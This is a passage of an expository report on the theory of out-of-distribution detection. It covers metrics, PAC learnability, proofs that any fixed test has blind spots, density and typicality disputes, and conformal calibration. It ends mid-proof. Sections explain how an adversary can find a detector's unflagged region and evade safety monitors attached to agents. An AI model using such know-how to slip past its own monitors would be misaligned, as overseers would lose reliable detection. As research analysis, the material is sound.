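# Theoretical limits on learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs

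## What a detector of unfamiliar inputs is asked to do

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning system did not come from the source of its training data. A program that sorts photographs of skin lesions may receive a photograph with no lesion in it, and it will still return one of the labels it was trained on. A detector running alongside the program should flag the photograph so that a doctor can disregard the label. Engineers have built many such detectors over the past decade and tested them mostly on images. Theorists have been slower to work out when a detector's performance can be guaranteed, which depends heavily on what the unfamiliar inputs might be.

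The task is harder to define for an agent, a system that acts repeatedly in an environment. Suppose an agent has learned a board game by self-play, playing against copies of itself. Its training data are the positions that arise in these games, and how often each arises defines its self-play distribution. Now it meets an opponent who makes legal moves that no copy would make. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) showed that superhuman Go programs lose to such opponents. We would like the agent to notice that the game is unfamiliar. For a program, noticing can only mean that some computation on the position gives a different result, and that this difference changes what the program does next, so that it stops, asks a person, or hands over to a safer controller. Declining to answer or act is called abstention.

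Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) present *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors attached to agents. They fit a detector to records of the agent acting under its training conditions. The detector then scores every time step, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence of an anomaly. They point out that an image classifier receives its inputs from outside, whereas an agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so a state the detector misses at step 40 also affects what the agent sees at step 41.

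The opponent also affects which states an agent sees. In experiments on the card game Big 2, agents that trained against their own current version did better than agents that trained only against one fixed, scripted player, even when tested against that player. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) hypothesizes that the scripted player kept steering games through the same parts of the game tree, so the agent saw a narrower range of states. Self-play widens this range, but an opponent trying to win can go beyond it by picking any reachable state, meaning any state that some legal sequence of its moves can bring about against the agent.

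### Counting a detector's mistakes

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if some other source produced or chose it. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it can produce examples. If two supports overlap, an input in the overlap can come from either source, and no rule can determine which from the input alone.

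A detector is a rule that accepts an input as familiar or flags it as unfamiliar. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. Take an invented detector with only three possible scores, tried on 100 ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs:

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most familiar) | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 (least familiar) | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

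The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. If the detector flags only inputs with score 3, the false alarm rate is 5/100, or 5%, and the miss rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it also flags inputs with score 2, both rates are 20%. Moving the threshold to reduce one rate tends to increase the other.

Researchers usually summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 50 = 5,000 such pairs. The OOD input scores higher in 3,650 of them and ties in 1,100, so the AUROC is (3,650 + 550)/5,000 = 0.84. Random scores would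 give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A high AUROC can mislead because even a perfect value shows only that some threshold would have separated the two groups, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) explain in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, but a deployed system must use one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what inputs it will receive. They also found that papers differ in which class they call "positive", so "FPR@95" is a false alarm rate in some papers and a miss rate in others. For the table above, FPR@95 is 40% if it means the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

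For an agent, the rates apply at every step. With a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a game of 100 moves would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%, if alarms at different moves were independent.

### New, from elsewhere, or about to go wrong

The word "unfamiliar" can mean three different things: that the input is unlike anything in the agent's training data, that it came from a different source from that data, or that the agent will make an error on it.

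Writers disagree on which of these they mean. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as identifying situations that an agent did not encounter in training, which is the question about novelty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that the field of learning agents has no concrete definition, partly because earlier work treated several independent causes as one, such as unfamiliar states and changes in how the environment responds. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise even the standard definition, a difference in distribution, and split it into four types of data. This report uses the definition about the source because most of the theorems are about that.

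An experiment with photographs shows that the answers can differ for the same input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes on increasingly brightened test images. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. One photograph of a cat kept its correct label even at the brightest setting, while one of a frog was mislabeled with no brightening at all. Neither picture was in the training set, so both were literally new, but only the brightened cat came from an altered source and only the frog produced an error. An input can also come from a different source without being new, as when an opponent unlike the agent plays a textbook opening and reaches a position the agent has met thousands of times.

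Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect answer to the source question would help with errors. They knew which test images were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that is always right about the source. In 18 tests, the OOD images showed classes the network had never learned. In at least half of these tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ID images. The results were worse with altered images and with images doctored to fool the network. They conclude that one should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches and drop the source question. That is hard to dispute where labelled test data exist. But nobody has labels for the states that a future adversary will choose, so the source question still matters.

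A more moderate proposal keeps both questions and gives each its own score and threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers. The system accepts an answer only if the input passes as ID and the predicted label passes as trustworthy.

Many working detectors measure something else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that detectors built on a classifier's confidence measure uncertainty about which known label fits. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. The same kind of classifier may have low confidence on an ordinary photograph, similar to its training data, that contains several objects.

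### PAC learning

The standard theory of learning from examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It covers ordinary prediction, where training and test inputs come from the same source, but most of the vocabulary in theorems about detection comes from it.

A learner receives a sample of m inputs drawn independently from a source it does not know, each with its correct yes-or-no label. It must then pick one rule from a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate rules fixed beforehand. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same source. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error we tolerate, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest probability we tolerate of drawing a sample that leads the learner to a rule with error above ε. The class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at which the learner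 stays within both limits whatever the source is.

In the realizable case, some rule in the class makes no errors, and the learner's error must be at most ε. The agnostic case does not assume such a rule exists, so the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class, which may be poor.

For a finite class in the realizable case, the proof takes a few lines. Let the learner pick any rule that fits the whole sample.

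1. A bad rule, one with error above ε, labels a single random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It therefore fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. If the class has |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ once m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

With 1,000 rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, a sample of 231 examples is enough.

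Most useful classes are infinite, so the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) replaces the number of rules as the measure of a class's size. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels everything left of some cut on a line "yes" and everything else "no". These rules can label one point either way, but with two points they can never label the left one "no" and the right one "yes", so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, and upright rectangles in the plane have dimension 4. If a class can label 2m points in every way, seeing the labels of m of them gives no information about the rest. A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The required sample grows roughly as d/ε in the realizable case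 (up to a logarithmic factor) and as d/ε² in the agnostic case.

The source does not appear in these formulas because it supplies both the training examples and the test inputs used to measure error. If a rule is wrong on a region with 5% of the probability, about 5% of training examples fall in that region, so a large enough sample reveals the error. This works for any source, as long as the test inputs come from it too. The argument fails when test inputs come from elsewhere, as they can in detection, because a region that has probability zero in training, and so never contains a training example, can have probability one in testing.

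Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, explain that OOD detection needs assumptions about the distributions, unlike ordinary agnostic PAC theory, which is distribution-free. They express these assumptions as a domain space, the set of pairs of ID and OOD distributions that the learner must handle. The learner can use the set but isn't told which pair it faces, and it trains only on ID examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, compare this to a PAC problem in which all examples with one of the two labels are removed before training.

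They also distinguish two forms of success. Under uniform learnability, one sample size, fixed in advance, gives the promised accuracy for every pair in the domain space. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner reaches the promised accuracy and with probability 1 stops after finitely many samples, but the number depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can say beforehand how much data to collect. Classical learning theory has a similar split. Rules on a line given by the sign of a polynomial have infinite VC dimension if the degree is unbounded, so no single sample size works for all of them. For each degree, however, a finite sample suffices, and the learner can try successively higher degrees.

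### Four strengths of guarantee

A guarantee about detection has to limit false alarms, since a detector that flags everything misses nothing. Given such a limit, guarantees differ in which OOD inputs they cover. In order of increasing strength, the miss rate may be low for:

1. inputs from one known OOD source, on average;
2. inputs from every source in a stated family, for example all sources whose inputs lie at least some fixed distance from the training support;
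3. inputs from every source whatever;
4. every single input that an adversary may pick.

The last two differ in whether the inputs are chosen before or after training, though they look alike because a source could produce one input over and over. Suppose the inputs outside the training support fall into 100 regions, and the trained detector fails to flag inputs from one of them, picked at random. Any source fixed before training gets 1% of its inputs through on average, however it spreads them across the regions. An adversary who can examine the finished detector finds the unflagged region and gets through every time. In a game, an opponent who has found one line of play that beats the agent without raising a flag can repeat it for as long as the agent keeps giving the same replies.

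A detector for a game-playing agent has an easier task, for two reasons. The adversary can only use states it can reach by legal moves, so the detector can ignore all others. And wrongly accepting a state does no harm if the agent plays well from it, which raises the question about errors again.

These guarantees need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can estimate the miss rate for a known source, because one can draw samples from it. Only a proof can cover an infinite family of sources, and its conclusion is no more reliable than its assumptions, which experiments may support or undermine. A single game in which an opponent leads the agent into a blunder with no flag refutes the claim that the agent notices every dangerous reachable state, but even ten thousand uneventful games cannot prove it.

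## Proofs that no fixed test catches every unfamiliar input

Suppose the designer of a detector knows the exact probability of every input under the ID distribution P. No real designer does, but the assumption removes every error that comes from learning on a finite sample, so any remaining failure comes from the detection problem itself. The detector receives one input x, drawn either from P or from some other distribution Q. It computes a number φ(x), the test statistic, and flags x if φ(x) falls in a rejection region that the designer chose beforehand. The power of the test is the probability that it flags x when x comes from Q, or one minus the miss rate.

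A detector could also ignore x and flag 20% of inputs at random. Its false alarm rate and its power against every Q would both be 20%, so a useful test needs power higher than its false alarm rate.

### Every statistic has a blind spot

Suppose an in-distribution source P has twelve possible outcomes, eight with probability 0.1 each and four with probability 0.05 each. The obvious test scores each outcome by its probability under P and flags the four rarer ones, for a false alarm rate of 20%. Now suppose an OOD source produces only two of these outcomes, a common one with probability 0.8 and a rare one with probability 0.2. This source is very different from P, but the test flags only 20% of its inputs, which is no better than flagging at random. If an OOD source always produces the same common outcome, the test does worse than random because it never flags anything.

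Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that the same thing happens with any non-degenerate statistic. "Non-degenerate" means that, with positive probability under P, the value of φ(x) does not settle which input x was. For any such statistic there is a distribution Q, different from P, against which power equals the false alarm rate for every choice of rejection region. The proof constructs Q:

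1. For each value t that leaves x unsettled, split the inputs with φ(x) = t into two groups, A and B, each with positive probability given t.
2. Pick a number λ between 0 and 1. Among the inputs with value t, multiply the probabilities in A by λ and leave those in B alone. Then divide both by λ·P(A | t) + P(B | t), so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Keep the probability of each value t as it was under P. This completes the definition of Q.
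4. Q gives the A groups less probability than P does, so the two distributions differ.
5. The statistic φ(x) has the same distribution under both. It therefore lands in any given rejection region equally often under both, so power equals the false alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5.

In the twelve-outcome example, let A contain four of the common outcomes and set λ = 1/2. The probabilities of those four fall from 0.1 to about 0.067 each, those of the other four common outcomes rise to about 0.133, and those of the rare outcomes do not change. The two-outcome example uses λ = 0. The same is true of continuous inputs. A round Gaussian has constant density along any circle about its centre, so a source can move points around their circles without changing the distribution of densities.

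A statistic that gives every input a different value does not meet the condition. But once the designer fixes a rejection region, the flag is a statistic with only two values, each shared by many inputs. The proposition therefore applies to the flag, although a different region may need a different Q.

### Each test has its own blind spot

For every test there is a source that the test cannot tell from P, but no single source defeats every test. In the example, a rule that flags the two outcomes the OOD source uses catches all its inputs, at a false alarm rate of 15%. If the designer knows Q, the most powerful test at a given false alarm rate flags inputs for which the ratio q(x)/p(x) is high, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Zhang and colleagues call detection impossible without constraints on Q, which is right if the task is to beat chance against every Q at once. Their result leaves open whether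 one test could beat chance against all the sources that occur in practice.

A shorter argument covers detectors that use randomness. Let r(x) be the probability that the detector flags x. The average of r(x) under P is the false alarm rate α, so r(x) is at most α for at least one x. Against a source that always produces this x, the detector's power is at most α. So no detector has power above α against every source, and flagging each input with probability α achieves that bound.

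The result is worse for a detector that doesn't use randomness, because it either always flags a given input or always accepts it. Its miss rate is 100% for any source that stays inside the accepted region, and an adversary who knows the region needs only one input from it to evade detection.

All these evasive sources can produce inputs that P could also have produced. If the supports of P and Q do not overlap, a designer who knows P can avoid both false alarms and missed OOD inputs by flagging exactly the inputs with p(x) = 0. A finite sample from P, however, does not show where its support ends.

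Zhang and colleagues' second proposition states that every test makes errors if Q can produce inputs in the support of P. This is true for discrete outcomes, because when both sources can produce an outcome, accepting it risks a miss and flagging it risks a false alarm. For continuous inputs, their wording is slightly too broad. Suppose P is uniform on a square and Q is uniform on its diagonal. The supports overlap, but a rule that flags exactly the points on the diagonal makes no errors, because P produces a point on the diagonal with probability zero. The conclusion does hold when both sources have positive density on a common region.

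Zhang and colleagues also show that when P and Q overlap, a wrong model of P can detect inputs from Q better than the right one. Suppose P gives outcome a probability 0.6 and outcome b 0.4, while Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Under the correct model of P, ranking the less probable outcome as more suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.35, worse than chance. A wrong model proportional to p(x)/q(x) assigns about 0.14 to a and 0.86 to b. Ranking by this model reverses the order and raises the AUROC to 0.65, because the model's errors contain information about Q.

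### Several statistics at once

One response is to compute many numbers instead of one. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* by extending the proposition. They construct two OOD sources, reducing the A groups for one and the B groups for the other. The statistic has the same distribution under P and both new sources, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of unfamiliar input from each other either.

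Their own method adds noise to an input in stages and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore it at each stage. Several measures compare each noisy version with its restoration. In a test with small photographs as ID data, combining scores helped more with identifying the type of OOD input than with detecting it. A classifier that used all these measures identified the type correctly 71% of the time, against 53% for the best single score. A classifier that combined the scores of ten existing detectors also reached 71%. For detection alone, the new method had an average AUROC of 0.83, and the best single score had 0.84.

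Adding statistics reduces the number of sources that can evade a detector, because an evasive source must match P on all of them jointly. Suppose a second statistic divides the eight common outcomes into two groups of four. A source that puts probability 0.8 on one common outcome no longer matches P, but a source that puts 0.4 on one outcome in each group still does. However many numbers a detector computes, it must finally either flag or not flag, so the argument about flags still applies. Jaziri and colleagues prove their result only for single numbers and do not show that using several numbers avoids it.

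The limiting case is a detector that combines every test a computer could run. There are only countably many such tests, so one can add up their scores with weights that sum to 1. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses this construction, called a universal critic, and notes that no program can compute it. According to *What makes an image realistic?* (2024), a universal critic is as strong as any likelihood-ratio test, up to a constant that depends on that test's complexity.

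The universal critic still has a blind spot because of the constant. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, every sequence has probability 2^−1000, so probability alone can't distinguish one sequence from another. A universal critic in effect scores a sequence by how much shorter than 1,000 bits the shortest program that prints it is. It gives 1,000 heads a very high score, because a tiny program prints them. But fewer than one sequence in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence. Nearly all sequences therefore pass, and a source that repeats one of them passes every time. A test designed to catch that source would have to contain the whole sequence, which makes the test so complex that the constant cancels its advantage over the critic.

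### Low density depends on the coordinates

Another problem with the rule "flag what is improbable" is that, for continuous inputs, its results can depend on how the input is measured. Each exact input has probability zero, so detectors use density instead. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the input is measured.

Suppose a sensor reading lies between 0 and 1, with density 1.8 on the lower half and 0.2 on the upper half. The lower half contains 90% of the probability, and a rule that flags the lowest-density readings first starts with the upper half. If we record the same readings on a scale that stretches the lower half by a factor of 18, that half still contains 90% of the probability, but its density drops to 0.1, so the rule flags the common readings first. With a factor of 9, the density is 0.2 everywhere, and the rule cannot rank the readings.

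Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from a principle: with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdicts should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change loses no information. Density scoring violates this. If z = f(x), the density at z is p(x) divided by |det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. They show how far the violation can go:

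- **Flattening.** If P has positive density on a convex region, some change of coordinates turns it into a uniform distribution on a cube. It replaces each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it.
- **Reordering.** For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is a change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals s(x). It alters only the last coordinate, stretching it at each point by p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) ÷ (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x).
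- **Swapping.** In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two interior points and leave the overall distribution exactly as it was. So even a designer who has arranged for the data to follow a standard Gaussian does not thereby know which points are outliers.

One of their examples uses ordinary pixel values. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black shades take up a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density. A viewer would notice the white pixels at once, but a rule based on density treats them like the rest.

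Density scoring may still work in particular coordinates, but its success then depends partly on knowledge built into the choice of coordinates. A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels, but its denominator is a guess about where outliers come from. Scoring by density alone also relies on such a guess, because it is equivalent to a ratio test against outliers spread uniformly over the chosen coordinates.

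Discrete inputs, such as positions on a Go board, have true probabilities, which relabelling does not change. But these probabilities depend on which inputs someone chooses to count as the same. Counting a position and its rotations and reflections as one outcome instead of eight can change its probability up to eightfold.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support stays outside it in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can rank it above an in-distribution point. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data gives every point positive density, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies lie outside the support. Both arguments are mathematically correct, but they differ in what they assume about whether anomalies lie outside the support. The two sides of a related dispute also disagree about this assumption.

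### The typical-set dispute

Image models often give higher density to simple images from other datasets than to their training data, yet they never generate such images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that density was the wrong quantity to test.

The most likely single outcome can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But about 2.4 × 10^23 sequences have 75 heads and only one has 100, so in practice nobody ever sees all heads. Similarly, a Gaussian with d independent coordinates of variance 1 has its highest density at the centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. For a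 colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the distance is about 55.

The typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average under P, the entropy H. Nalisnick and colleagues flag an input when |−log p(x) − H| is large, so their test can flag an input because its density is too high. They estimate H from the training data, set the threshold with held-out data, and can average over a batch of inputs to increase the test's statistical power.

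Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of set is arbitrary. Replacing one sequence with 75 heads in the coin's typical set with the sequence of all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so "small and very probable" cannot be the reason for calling all heads an outlier. They also object to the overlap that the proposal requires. If pictures of house numbers had high density under a distribution of animals and vehicles, no detector could separate the two perfectly, and samples from that distribution should eventually include a house number. They find this implausible, though they admit that nobody can test it.

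Their own explanation is that the models are wrong, perhaps only slightly. Let P be uniform over a million outcomes, and let a model shift 1% of the probability onto 10,000 outcomes that P never produces. The model gives each of these a probability of 10^−6 and each true outcome 0.99 × 10^−6. It therefore rates every impossible outcome as more likely than any possible one, even though 99% of its samples are outcomes that P can produce.

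The typical-set view has had defenders. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) had already argued that the success of their own outlier test is evidence against blaming the models. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) give a reason why even a perfect model could fail. The average of log p(x) over inputs from Q equals −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q), where the KL divergence measures how far Q is from P and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied the inputs from Q are. A source with little variety can therefore have a high average log p(x) despite being far from P. In the twelve-outcome example, with natural logarithms, the OOD source has a divergence of 1.94 and an entropy of 0.50, which add up to exactly the entropy of P, 2.44. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede, however, that if the supports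 of P and Q do not overlap, a perfect model would give inputs from Q infinitely low values, and real models do not.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) agree with Zhang and colleagues that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have separate supports. They disagree that poor fit explains the failure, because the models they tested also scored their own generated images below unfamiliar ones. They argue that simple images occupy a region with fewer dimensions, where a model can assign very high density but almost no probability. They therefore flag an input if either its density or its local dimension is low. Their explanation is similar to the example with a million outcomes, where the model's error also involves little total probability.

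Benchmark results do not settle whether the typical set is the right definition of "familiar". Defenders of that definition can point to *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), which cites superior performance on several benchmarks for a score motivated by typicality. But if models wrongly give some unfamiliar images too much density, a test that flags unusually high density will catch them whether or not the definition is right.

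The dispute matters less for guarantees than it may seem to, because the typicality score is a function of p(x). A source that matches P in the distribution of p(x) therefore evades both typicality and density scoring. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail when the typical set of Q lies inside that of the model. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows how to construct such inputs. The model encodes each image as a vector that should follow a Gaussian, and rescaling the vectors of unfamiliar images to length √d moves them all into the typical set. A practical difficulty is that the typical set of a learned model often overlaps little with the true one, as *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) showed in experiments with artificial distributions.

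### False alarms can be bounded without knowing the outliers

False alarms concern only P, and the designer has samples from P. A method called conformal inference turns those samples into a guarantee, whatever score the detector uses. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe it as follows, except that here a higher score means a less familiar input. Train the score on one part of the data and set aside n further ID inputs for calibration. For a new input, compute

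p-value = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and flag the input if the p-value is at most the chosen level.

With 999 calibration inputs and a level of 5%, the detector flags a new input if at most 49 calibration inputs score at least as high, because (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05. If the new input is ID, it comes from the same source as the calibration inputs and nothing distinguishes it from them. Without ties, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top 50, so the probability of a flag is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

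The argument requires the 999 calibration inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The score must also not depend on the calibration data, a condition that *ConfHit* (2026) also states when it adapts these p-values to check computer-generated designs. Successive positions in a game are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. One remedy is to calibrate on 999 whole games of self-play, giving each game the highest score that any of its positions receives. A further game of self-play then has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however many moves it has.

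The 5% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, and a designer has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that gives the distribution of the actual rate. If scores vary continuously, this distribution is Beta(50, 950) here, with mean 5% and standard deviation about 0.7 percentage points. An unlucky designer could have a rate above 6% for as long as the detector runs. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that, with a probability chosen in advance, are valid for the particular calibration set in use. These p-values somewhat reduce the detector's power. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

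Reusing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs depend on each other. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the method's false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

The guarantee holds even for a useless score. After calibration, a detector that scores inputs at random has a false alarm rate of 5%, but it also catches only 5% of the inputs from any OOD source. A detector with a good score may catch nearly everything from the sources its designer had in mind. It still catches only 5% of inputs from a source with the same score distribution as P, and none from an adversary who stays in the accepted region. More calibration data would make the false alarm rate more precise but would not change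 those two detection rates, because the data all come from P.

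## Proofs that normal examples alone are not enough to learn a detector

A real learner has only a sample from P, but it may also know something about the domain space, for example that the ID and OOD supports never overlap. Fang and colleagues asked when such knowledge lets a learner find a good detector from ID examples alone. Their results for large domain spaces are mostly negative, and Garov and Chaudhuri later strengthened them.

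### What "learnable" means

Suppose that a share α of the test inputs comes from the OOD source and the rest from the ID source. The risk of a rule is then

risk = (1 − α) × (error rate on ID inputs) + α × (miss rate).

If the rule can only accept or flag an input, its error rate on ID inputs is its false alarm rate. If the ID inputs have class labels, the error rate also includes inputs that the rule accepts but misclassifies.

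The learner receives n labelled ID examples and must choose a rule from a hypothesis space H. Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if some learner's expected risk is within ε(n) of the lowest risk that any rule in H achieves, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. This is uniform learnability, because the same ε(n) must hold for every pair of sources in the domain space. ID examples contain no information about α, so the main results concern domain spaces in which each pair can occur with any α from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and the learner has to do well for all of them.

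Because the definition compares the learner with the best rule in H, detection can be learnable even if the learner is inaccurate. If H contains only one rule, and that rule is useless, detection is still learnable because the learner can only pick that rule. When detection is not learnable, H contains a clearly better rule for some pair of sources than the learner can reliably find.

### The linear condition

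Suppose the ID source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and the OOD source is uniform from 1 to 3. A sensible rule accepts everything below 1 and flags everything above 2, so it can make errors only in the overlap between 1 and 2, which contains half of each source's probability. Accepting the overlap gives a risk of α/2, and flagging it gives (1 − α)/2. The lowest possible risk is therefore min(α, 1 − α)/2.

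| α | Accept the overlap | Flag the overlap | Flag half of it | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each row of the table is a problem only because the learner must choose a column before it knows the row. Suppose the learner flags a share s of the overlap on average. Its risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by about s/2 when α is close to 0 and by about (1 − s)/2 when α is close to 1. These two excesses add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more, however many ID examples the learner has.

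The general argument is the same:

1. The learner's choice of rule depends on ID examples, whose distribution does not depend on α. Its average error rate on ID inputs and its average miss rate are therefore two fixed numbers for a given n, and its expected risk is a straight line in α.
2. Each rule in H also has a risk that is a straight line in α. The lowest risk at each α is the lower edge of all these lines, which is a concave curve: it can bend downwards but never upwards.
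3. If the learner succeeds, its straight lines get arbitrarily close to this curve as n grows, so the curve must itself be straight.

Fang and colleagues call this requirement the linear condition. For every α, the lowest risk in H must equal (1 − α) times the lowest ID error rate in H plus α times the lowest miss rate in H. Equivalently, for any tolerance, H must contain a single rule whose ID error rate and miss rate are both within that tolerance of the lowest in H. The example violates this condition because the lowest ID error rate and the lowest miss rate are both zero, which makes the weighted sum zero for every α, but the lowest risk rises to 1/4 at α = 1/2.

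They also ran a simulation with ten classes of ID points and an overlapping rectangle of OOD points. They trained a network on up to 25,000 ID points and used a common detection score computed from its outputs. The average risk was necessarily a straight line in α, but the lowest possible risk had a bend, so the two could not match at every α.

If the domain space contains only one pair of sources, the linear condition is also sufficient. Both sources are then known from the start, so the learner can ignore the data and output a rule that is nearly best on both counts. When the condition fails in this case, the only missing information is α. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that if the learner is also given α, detection can be learnable despite overlap. With α = 0.1 in the example, the learner accepts inputs in the overlap. A designer who fixes a false alarm rate in advance also doesn't have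 to guess α, but must tolerate whatever misses result.

### All possible sources

Ordinary PAC learning would use the domain space of all pairs of sources. In this space, detection is not learnable for any H containing two rules that disagree about whether to accept some input.

The proof needs only one input, x, that one rule accepts and another rejects. Suppose the ID and OOD sources both always produce x, and its ID class label is the one the accepting rule gives it. The accepting rule then has no ID errors and the rejecting rule has no misses, so the line in the linear condition is zero. But every rule is wrong about x for one of the two sources, so the lowest risk is min(α, 1 − α). The requirement that two rules disagree excludes only the trivial case in which the learner has no decision to make.

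Fang and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem about overlap, which has three conditions. The two sources must overlap on a region where both have positive probability. H must contain rules with ID error rates arbitrarily close to zero, and rules with miss rates arbitrarily close to zero. The last two conditions put both ends of the curve at zero, and the overlap keeps the middle above zero. If the ID classes overlap each other, every rule makes some errors on ID inputs, so the theorem does not apply. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases.

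### Disjoint supports with a limited set of rules

An obvious response is to exclude overlap. If the supports of the two sources never meet, some rule separates them perfectly, although H may not contain it. Fang and colleagues prove that detection over all pairs with disjoint supports is still not learnable if H meets three conditions:

- For every input, some rule in H flags it.
- The accept-or-flag decisions of the rules in H have finite VC dimension.
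- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule in H can accept.

Suppose each rule accepts one interval on a line and flags everything else, which gives a VC dimension of 2. Let the ID source produce the points 1 and 3 with equal probability, and let the OOD source always produce 2. Some intervals contain both ID points and others avoid the OOD point, but any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. The lowest risk is min(α, (1 − α)/2), which is zero at α = 0 and α = 1 but 1/3 at α = 1/3. This is not linear in α, so the linear condition fails even though the supports are disjoint.

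In another example, each rule flags exactly one point and accepts the rest. The ID source always produces 1, while the OOD source always produces 2 in one case and always produces 3 in the other. Each case has a perfect rule, but the learner sees only 1s and cannot tell which case it is in. Since it can flag only one point, it must miss at least half of the OOD inputs on average in at least one of the two cases.

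The proof shows that every H meeting the conditions has one of these two difficulties:

1. Let v be the VC dimension. By the third condition, some rule accepts at least v + 2 points.
2. Because the VC dimension is only v, the rules in H cannot produce every pattern of accepting and flagging on these points. A counting argument shows that at least one missing pattern accepts some of the points and flags others.
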